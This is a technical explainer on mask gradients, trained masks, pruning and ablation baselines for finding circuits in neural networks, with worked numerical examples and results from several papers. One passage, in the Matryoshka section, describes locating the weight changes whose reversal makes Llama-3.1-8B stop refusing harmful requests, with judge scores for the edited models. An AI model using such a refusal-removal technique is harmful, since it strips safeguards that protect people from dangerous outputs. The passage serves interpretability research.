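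The straight-through method runs the network with the binary mask, but in the backward pass it treats the step from score to mask as if it had a slope of 1. Each score then moves by the learning rate times the mask gradient, evaluated at a mask value of 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A common variant uses the slope of a sigmoid instead of 1, so scores near the threshold move most and the scores of units that are clearly on or off hardly move.

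Straight-through gradients are biased. For the unit that raises the logit from −1 to 2, the average loss over random on/off masks has a slope of −1.19 at every presence probability p. The average straight-through gradient is p·g(1) + (1 − p)·g(0), which is −0.54 for p = 0.9, −1.28 for p = 0.5 and −2.01 for p = 0.1.

ReinMax (Liu et al., 2023) treats straight-through as a first-order estimate and improves it with a rule that uses the gradients at both ends. For a single on/off mask, weighting the two ends equally is the trapezoid rule, which gives −1.28 at every p. One way to get equal weights is to divide each gradient at 1 by 2p and each gradient at 0 by 2(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the rare gradients at 0 are then multiplied by five, which adds noise. ReinMax also shares the trapezoid rule's weakness when the loss is flat at both ends, as in the saturated attention weight example.

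The concrete distribution avoids the binary choice during training by drawing random masks between 0 and 1:

v = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, α is trainable, and a smaller β pushes v closer to 0 or 1, though v never reaches either. The hard-concrete distribution stretches v to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With α = 1 and β = 2/3, the mask is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and fractional in the rest. The probability that a mask is not zero changes smoothly with α, so training can apply the penalty to that probability.

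Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) puts hard-concrete masks on the connections of a transformer. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), it adjusts the sparsity penalty during training to steer the circuit towards a chosen size. Masking connections requires a very large number of masks when the units are small, since 2.3 million connections lead from one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 to the next when every neuron counts separately. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) therefore masks units instead, from whole blocks down to single neurons, in one training run with a separate penalty for each kind of unit. It reports smaller circuits than earlier methods and 5 to 10 times lower memory use. The circuit for the IOI task needed every feed-forward block, while the one for Greater-Than worked without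 most of them.

Haider and colleagues train the masks to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output. The gradient of this divergence is zero when every mask is 1, but random sampling of the masks and the sparsity penalty move them away from 1 during training.

### What rounding can undo

Fractional masks allow settings that no on/off network can reach. If a unit is twice as strong as it should be and the loss is (2m − 1)², training sets its mask m to 0.5, which brings the loss to 0. Rounding the mask to either 0 or 1 raises the loss to 1.

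The penalty can also leave masks at fractional values. For the unit that raises the logit from −1 to 2, a penalty of 1.3 makes the mask settle at 0.42, where the task loss is 0.57. Rounding the mask to 0 is correct at this penalty, because keeping the unit reduces the task loss by only 1.19, but rounding raises the task loss to 1.31. The loss measured before rounding is therefore a poor estimate of the final circuit's loss.

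Rounding a hard-concrete mask can strengthen a unit instead. Haider and colleagues keep every unit whose mask is more likely to be positive than zero. With log α = −1 and β = 2/3, half of the sampled mask values are below 0.12 and only 7% are exactly 1, but the rule still turns the unit fully on.

One remedy is to make the masks steadily more binary during training. Arora and colleagues' implementation of differentiable binary masking divides each score by a temperature that falls from 50 to 0.1, then applies a sigmoid, which is nearly a step function by the end of training. Another remedy is to run the network with binary masks from the start and approximate only the backward pass.

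### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses binary masks from the start. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Each unit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. A unit that is switched off is set to its average over the training data.

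The mask training works as follows:

1. Each unit gets a score between −1 and 1. The suggested starting values are around 0.1, so nearly all units begin on.
2. The network runs with a unit on if its score is positive and replaced by its average otherwise.
3. The objective is the task loss plus a price for each unit kept. The backward pass uses a sigmoid slope in place of the step's.
4. After training, a search finds the number of units that just reaches the target loss, usually 0.15. This number sometimes differs substantially from the number that training had kept.
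5. A final fit rescales and shifts the output logits, because the pruned networks often give badly calibrated probabilities.

Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the last step is principled in general. Because of this step, the reported loss is for the circuit plus two fitted numbers per task, not the circuit alone.

At every target loss, the trained masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the units with the highest gradient scores. Hard-concrete masks did not beat these trained masks either. However, the trained masks had a large advantage in effort, because Gao and colleagues tuned their settings for each model and task over 256 pruning runs. The first runs generally gave poor results, so a single run with an untuned penalty or learning rate could have done much worse.

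At the same loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact network severely damaged performance on the task, so the selected units are necessary as well as sufficient.

### Learned features in Gemma 9B

*Pruning weight-sparse models* does not address whether trained masks work in an ordinary large model, but *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* does. Its units are learned features at four points in the model's residual stream, about ten layers apart, and its baseline is each feature's average at the same position in the prompt. The researchers trained masks so that the circuit's difference between the right and wrong logits matched the full model's, and compared the results with integrated gradients.

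The trained masks recovered more of the model's performance with fewer features on every task tested. The advantage was largest when the model had to predict whether looking up a name in a Python dictionary would cause an error, where integrated gradients never recovered half of the performance. The two methods were closer on subject–verb agreement. One trained circuit recovered 95% of the performance with fewer than 20 features.

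One possible reason for the trained masks' advantage is that training selects features that work together, whereas one-off scores are calculated for each feature separately. Part of the advantage may also come from training the masks to optimise the same logit difference that is used in the comparison.

The circuits were fairly consistent across sparsity penalties. Ten runs with different penalties gave circuits of different sizes, but nearly all the features in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones.

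### Matryoshka attribution

A fixed price gives one circuit size, so every other size requires another training run. Arora and colleagues replace the price with a random budget. Each unit has a score, starting at 0. At every training step, their method draws a budget k, the total mask value to distribute among n units, and sets

mᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)

with the same c for all units, chosen so that the masks add up to k. The network runs with these fractional masks, and the gradient updates the scores. A larger budget raises every mask, so the final scores give one ranking from which a circuit of any size can be cut. The circuits fit inside one another like the Russian dolls that give the method its name.

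The gradient with respect to a score is

∂L/∂sᵢ = mᵢ·(1 − mᵢ)·(gᵢ − ḡ)

where gᵢ is the unit's mask gradient at the current setting and ḡ is a weighted average over all units, with the factors m·(1 − m) as weights. That factor is largest at a mask of 0.5, so it concentrates the updates on units near the edge of the circuit. Subtracting ḡ centres the gradients, because under a fixed budget a unit can gain only at the expense of others.

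For example, three units have masks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which use up a budget of 2, and mask gradients of −3, −1 and 0. The weighted average of the mask gradients is −0.88, and the gradients with respect to the scores are −0.19, −0.03 and +0.22. In this update, one of many that training adds up, gradient descent therefore raises the first score and lowers the third. The second unit also helps, but only slightly more than the average, so its score barely moves.

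At the first update, all scores are 0, so all masks equal k/n. With plain gradient descent, the expected update, averaged over the budgets, is proportional to integrated gradients along the path on which all masks move together, minus the average over units. The gradient at mask value t is weighted by 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle of the path. After the first update, the masks spread out, and each unit's gradient is computed with the units ranked highest so far mostly on.

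The next table shows average results over 12 combinations of models and tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The units are attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the input. The performance score is the one used earlier, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model on average. Compactness is the share of examples on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count more. All the circuits use binary masks.

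| Method | Backward passes per task | Performance score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Hard-concrete masks, one price | 3,000 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Differentiable binary masking, one price | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka, without learning | 500 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

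The version without learning scores almost the same as integrated gradients, as expected from the derivation of the first update. Learning then raises the performance score by more than half, which means the circuits answer more strongly, but it barely improves compactness, or how small a circuit can be while still giving the right answer. Ordinary trained masks do worse than integrated gradients on compactness because each run aims at one circuit size. Combining runs with many different sparsity penalties brings their performance scores within about 0.2 of Matryoshka's on the test set, but takes roughly 50 times as much compute.

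A high performance score is not evidence that a circuit resembles the model. Matryoshka's average score of 2.06 means its circuits favour the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model does. Matryoshka trains directly on this logit difference, which rewards removing units that work against the right answer. For connections, its score rises to 6.59, compared with 1.61 for integrated gradients and 2.53 for Edge Pruning. Arora and colleagues themselves list the unbounded logit difference as a flaw of the measure, and introduced compactness for that reason.

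Rounding the masks made little difference in these experiments. Training with binary masks and a sigmoid slope in the backward pass changed the score from 2.06 to 1.96 for units and from 6.59 to 6.88 for connections. Centring mattered more, since blocking the part of the gradient that passes through c lowered the score for units to 1.39. Plain straight-through gradients averaged 1.70 and scored only 0.25 on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, about the same as a random ranking.

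The results also depend somewhat on the random seed. Over three seeds, the average test score varied by 0.04, but Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the hardest multiple-choice questions had a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The main results use the seed that gave 2.99 on those questions.

Better evidence for training comes from an experiment that doesn't reward large logit differences. Arora and colleagues masked the weight changes between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for the 1% of weights that, if restored to their base values, would stop the model refusing harmful requests. They ranked the weights either by trained masks or by averaged gradients of the same objective. On a judge's scale for complying with harmful requests, the unaltered model scored 2.6, the model edited by averaged gradients 59.5, and the one edited by trained masks 84.0. The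 same kind of judge had supplied the training signal, and on a separate refusal test the difference was much smaller, 95.8 against 99.3. But the trained masks also did less harm to the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions, on which the unaltered model scored 74.7, the trained masks 71.7 and the averaged gradients 47.5.

### Small circuits that compute something else

Training searches an enormous number of subnetworks for one that gives the right output, but the original model might not use that subnetwork. A replication of the pruning method for weight-sparse models, on small language models trained on simple stories, shows how this happens.

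The ordinary task was to continue a phrase containing a name with "he" or "she", and pruning found circuits of about 10 units that solved it. The nonsense version required "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found circuits of about 30 units that solved this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. The larger size is a weak warning sign, but noticing it requires an ordinary task for comparison.

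Even on the sensible task, the pruned circuit worked differently from the original model. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the units that determine where the head attends, so the head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because its remaining units carried a strong signal only at the name.

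Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the training sentences, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun in 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

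Normalisation makes such circuits easier to find. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 7) and only the first number supports the right answer. Scaling the state to length 1 turns that number into 0.14. If pruning reduces the state to (0.5, 0.5), the same scaling gives 0.71, so the output receives five times as much of the useful signal even though the circuit has lost half of it. When the replication fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits with the same loss became much larger. This also improved the results on same-gender sentences in one model, but made them worse in a smaller one.

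The replication used a baseline of zero because it gave smaller circuits than the average did, which may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues also found that an easier baseline can hide part of a mechanism. Good scores were much easier to reach when removed units took their values from a paired prompt. But in a task where both prompts used the same variable name, the circuit could leave out the units that copied the name, since their values did not change between the prompts. Replacing removed units with random values from the training data is a harder test than using averages, and early attempts to pass it were much less successful. Gao and colleagues therefore do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful.

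Tests on the full model can reveal when a circuit matches the model's output but not how it works. In the Gemma 9B study of subject–verb agreement, removing five random sets of 14 features from both the model and a 55-feature circuit affected the two to a similar degree in many cases. The study's dictionary circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, which suggested that the model would answer wrongly when a name appeared in the dictionary as a value but not as a key. Given such a prompt, the full model assigned 66% probability to a number and only 8% to the error message that Python would print.

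## When can a mask gradient be called causal importance?

A trained mask can select a circuit that gives the right output in a way the full model does not, so reproducing the output is not enough to make a unit causally important. Researchers use the phrase in at least three senses:

- Necessity: removing the unit from the working network changes the output.
- Sufficiency: restoring the unit while everything else stays off brings the output back, at least in part.
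- Sensitivity to partial removal: some reduction in the unit's strength, not necessarily all the way to zero, changes the output.

A unit can be necessary but not sufficient, as when two units work only together, or sufficient but not necessary, as when either of two units is enough. Necessity and sufficiency also differ in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads once from the clean run, which tests necessity, and once from the corrupted run, which tests sufficiency. On the Greater-Than task, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

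A unit's mask gradient can at best estimate the unit's necessity when taken at 1 with all other units on, and its sufficiency when taken at 0 with all other units off. Both estimates can be wrong if the output doesn't change linearly with the mask value.

If the gradient at a mask value of 1 isn't zero, a small enough reduction in the unit's strength must change the output measure. If the gradient is zero, the output measure could still change at half strength, so the gradient can show that a unit matters under partial removal but not that it doesn't. This is a weak sense of mattering, and it covers too many units because a tiny slope on a single example is enough. To be useful, it needs a threshold for how much the output measure must change.

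### Removable by any amount

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines causal importance in terms of partial removal. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent computes one number from the layer's input and outputs a fixed direction scaled by that number. Multiplying the subcomponent by a number between 0 and 1 gives a presence mask with a baseline of zero.

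On a given input, a subcomponent is unimportant if one can remove any amount of it without changing the output, whatever happens to the other unimportant subcomponents at the same time. Its importance g lies between 0 and 1 and sets the lowest mask value that should be harmless. An importance of 0.95 means that one can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent, and an importance of 0 means that one can remove all of it or any part of it. Training works as follows:

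1. A small network predicts g for each subcomponent from the number that the subcomponent reads on the current input.
2. For each subcomponent, the method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and sets the mask to m = g + (1 − g)·r, which is spread evenly between g and 1.
3. The model runs with all these masks at once, and the loss penalises any difference from the original output.
4. A second penalty pushes every g towards 0. Without it, an importance of 1 everywhere would pass the previous step without removing anything.

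This test is stricter than checking for a small slope. The earlier saturated attention weight goes from 0.007 to 0.993 as the mask goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at a mask of 1 is only 0.066. If the importance were 0, the random masks would cover the whole range and lower the weight by 0.49 on average, so it would be immediately clear from the loss that this importance is too low. For every permitted mask to change the weight by less than 0.05, the importance must be at least 0.78. A unit with the same slope at 1 but a straight-line response would need an importance of only 0.25.

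The test also covers combinations. In the earlier example with the loss (m₁ − m₂)², two units cancel each other. With both on, both gradients are zero, and removing both leaves the loss unchanged. But removing either one alone raises the loss by 1, so each unit gets an importance of 1.

Under this definition, a unit can be important without being necessary. If either of two units is enough to produce the output, giving one an importance of 1 and the other 0 passes the test, because the first unit then always stays on. Which one gets the 1 is arbitrary, and removing only the "important" unit would leave the output unchanged because the other would take over. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledge that, because of self-repair, a subcomponent can be causally important for an output that does not causally depend on it.

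### Why the method dropped gradients

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on each input. It kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the output. They argue that errors in the scores are especially harmful when the scores determine which components are trained. If a gradient gives the wrong component a high score, training adjusts that component to do what another should do, so systematic errors in the scores carry over into the final decomposition.

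The new method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks with less tuning. This is only indirect evidence against gradients, because the method also removed the fixed number of active components and a penalty that shrank the components, and no experiment changed the gradients alone. In one toy network, the old method split an output matrix into 100 pieces, while the new one found 50 that always worked together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the new answer is right and attribute the old one to a badly chosen number of active components.

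### Searching for the worst removal

Random masks rarely combine in the way that damages the output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore adds masks chosen by an adversary. The adversary takes repeated gradient ascent steps on the masks to maximize the output error, but it can lower each mask only as far as that subcomponent's importance allows.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 were important at each position of the text. With random masks, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. With masks chosen by the adversary, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so a value of 40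 means the altered model gives almost no probability to some tokens that the original model rated likely. Masking some combinations of subcomponents rated unimportant can therefore ruin the output.

How much resistance to removals we should require is an open question. If small removals were harmful only in rare combinations, a strict adversary would force nearly every component to count as important. But without any adversarial test, a decomposition could use a separate component to reproduce the model's answer on each training example, which would explain nothing about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring resistance to the removals that someone would realistically perform.

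They also argue that ordinary trained masks are very unlikely to pass an adversarial test, because training tests only the chosen masks, not the partial removals around them. They give no measurements for this, but the small circuits that solved nonsense tasks make it plausible.

### What "off" means

All of these definitions depend on the baseline. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's output can harm a model's performance. Deletion, the only one that measures what the unit contributes, removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

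Suppose a unit outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the rest, and the loss is the squared difference between the original output and its replacement. The average loss is 101 if the replacement is zero and 1 if it is the unit's average output, 10. Both replacements remove all information about the input, so 100 of the 101 comes from using a value far outside the unit's normal range.

Optimal ablation replaces the unit with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the full model's own predictions. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average cannot be below its smallest member. In practice, Li and Janson start from the unit's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

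The table compares six baselines for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The last column gives the median component's loss increase under optimal ablation as a share of its increase under each baseline.

| Baseline | Rank correlation with the prompt with changed names | Optimal ablation's loss increase as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
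| Value on a random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over prompts with changed names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Value on the same prompt with changed names | 1 | 88.9% |

By this reasoning, about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component is spoofing. Zeroing also puts the components in a noticeably different order (the rank correlation is 0.590), so it does more than inflate every effect by the same factor.

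Optimal ablation measures only how much the model depends on a unit's information about the input. If a unit outputs the same value on every input, the best constant is that value, so the unit's importance is zero even if the network would fail without it.

Li and Janson reject gradients as a measure of importance because they are inherently local. Still, the gradient at 0 has a useful property with their baseline. At the best constant b, the average of ∂L/∂h over inputs is zero, since otherwise a slightly different constant would lower the loss. The average gradient at 0 is therefore

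mean of (a − b) · ∂L/∂h = mean of a · ∂L/∂h

which is the covariance between the unit's output and the slope. It is zero for a unit with a constant output, so it responds only to variation in the output.

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing a unit in an image classifier at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero, and therefore used zero in all its ablations. A possible explanation is that the networks use ReLUs, which output exactly zero on many inputs. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the others. Replacing its output with zero changes that one image by 10, for an average change of 1.0. Replacing it with its average of 1 changes that image by 9 and each of the others by 1, for an average change of 1.8. But if damage grows with the square of the change, zero does more damage, because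 the average squared change is 10 for zero and 9 for the average. Whether zero or the average does less damage therefore depends on the unit and on how later layers respond.

When a second prompt serves as the baseline, the choice of that prompt determines which units can appear important. In the IOI task, induction heads help detect a repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 5, an induction head, had the second-largest effect when the second prompt contained no repeated name. When the second prompt swapped the names instead, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. The swapped prompt still has a repeated name, so much of what these heads detect stays the same.

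### When patching and ablation disagree

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) derives how far the effects of patching and ablation can diverge in a simple additive model. The model's decision depends on the sign of a score, which is a sum that includes a contribution from each unit. Patching a unit from input A into input B changes the score by the unit's contribution on A minus its contribution on B. Zeroing the unit on B subtracts its contribution on B from the score, and the size of this change doesn't limit the size of the change from patching, or vice versa.

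Suppose two units each contribute +1 to the score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and nothing else contributes. The score is then 2 on A and −1 on B.

| Change made on input B | Score | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | – |
| Patch one unit from A | +0.5 | Yes |
| Zero one unit | −0.5 | No |

Each unit looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. The reverse happens when a unit contributes −3 to the score on both inputs, because patching it changes nothing but zeroing it raises the score by 3.

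Gradients are exact here because the score is linear in every mask. In the table's example, each unit's mask gradient on B is −1.5 when the baseline is its value on A and −0.5 when the baseline is zero, and both correctly predict the change. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from the baseline, and a better gradient method could not remove it. Khemais also proves that editing a component's output weights has the same effect as applying the same change to its activation during the run, so what matters is the replacement value.

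The experiments use only small transformers trained on synthetic recall tasks. In one network, patching the output of a single feed-forward layer changed the answer in 85% of cases, but removing the relevant directions from the layer's weights left 57% of the answers correct. The gap between these results is real, but a loss of 43% still suggests that the layer matters.

In a second network, removing two components together reversed the effect of removing one of them alone. Removing part of one attention head made the network give a specific wrong answer on 93% of inputs in one of the task's two formats, while it stayed 96% correct in the other. When Khemais also removed part of the feed-forward layer in the same block, the network was 99.7% correct in the first format and gave the wrong answer on 97.7% of inputs in the second. In the additive model, two removals that each erase the difference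 between the formats in a balanced way would leave the same error, so at least one of these removals must break the model's conditions.

Khemais measured how far such interactions made the networks deviate from the additive model. In 14 tests, a clear threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones. The threshold failed in 9 of the 39 tests in a larger set, so he withdrew that claim. He kept the weaker finding that predictions get worse as interactions grow, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

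### The case for gradients

A mask gradient is a causal quantity because the experimenter sets the mask. The gradient therefore describes the result of an intervention, not a correlation in the data, and for a small enough change in the mask it accurately predicts the effect of making that change. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) calls the average slope of an outcome with respect to a treatment the "local total effect" and integrates it between two treatment levels to obtain the total effect. If the treatment is the mask, the local total effect is the average mask gradient, and its integral from 0 to 1 is the effect of switching the unit on.

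Measures that don't involve an intervention can be much worse at predicting causal importance. Morcos and colleagues measured how selectively each unit responds to one class of images, which is often taken as a sign that the unit is important. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

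Gradients also make it possible to screen every unit in a model with billions of nodes, where direct testing is practical only for a small sample or for large groups. The rankings they produce are often good, as they were for the filters of image networks and the learned features in GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to trace how subcomponents influence one another, although they warn that these gradients are too small when an attention pattern is saturated.

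A mask gradient can be called a local causal effect, or an estimate of a unit's importance, but it isn't enough on its own to call the unit important or unimportant. For example, head L4H11 in GPT-2 small ranked low by gradient for IOI despite its large effect.

### Checking a claim

The following procedure combines the tests above. It starts with gradients for all units and uses actual removals where they are most informative.

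1. State the output measure, the data, the baseline and the background. "Head 9 in layer 9 matters for IOI" is incomplete, because that head has a much larger effect in the corrupted run than in the clean run. For an average over the training data, also check the gradients on individual examples, since training pushes the average towards zero.

2. Compare the gradients at both ends. For all units at once, this takes one backward pass with everything on and one with everything off. A large difference can come from curvature or from the change of background. To separate the two, switch off one shortlisted unit with the others on. Agreement between the ends is weaker evidence, because a saturated attention weight can be equally flat at both. The reliability score can flag some errors of this kind.

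3. Ablate the highest-scoring units and a random sample of the low-scoring ones. The first group reveals false alarms, and the second is the only check on what the ranking missed. If none of 60 randomly chosen low-scoring units has a large effect, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring units do. Among 10,000 units, that still leaves room for nearly 500 important ones, so a claim that nothing was missed needs a much larger sample or tests on groups.

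4. Test groups. Remove all the low-scoring units together, then remove the high-scoring ones and measure the remaining units again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores possible backups by how much the size of a unit's effect grows once the primary units are gone. It is worth keeping the sign as well. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, head 2 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small contributed −0.36 to the logit difference in the intact model and +0.24 after the removal of the name mover heads. Its effect became smaller, but the head went from harming the answer to supporting it. For a stronger test, lower the masks of the low-scoring units by different amounts and let gradient ascent search for the most damaging combination.

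5. Repeat the main removals with a second baseline and report where the results disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main experiments with averages in place of zeros for this purpose. Report errors in ranking, size and sign separately. If a unit matters with one baseline and not with another, give both results, since they answer different questions about the unit.
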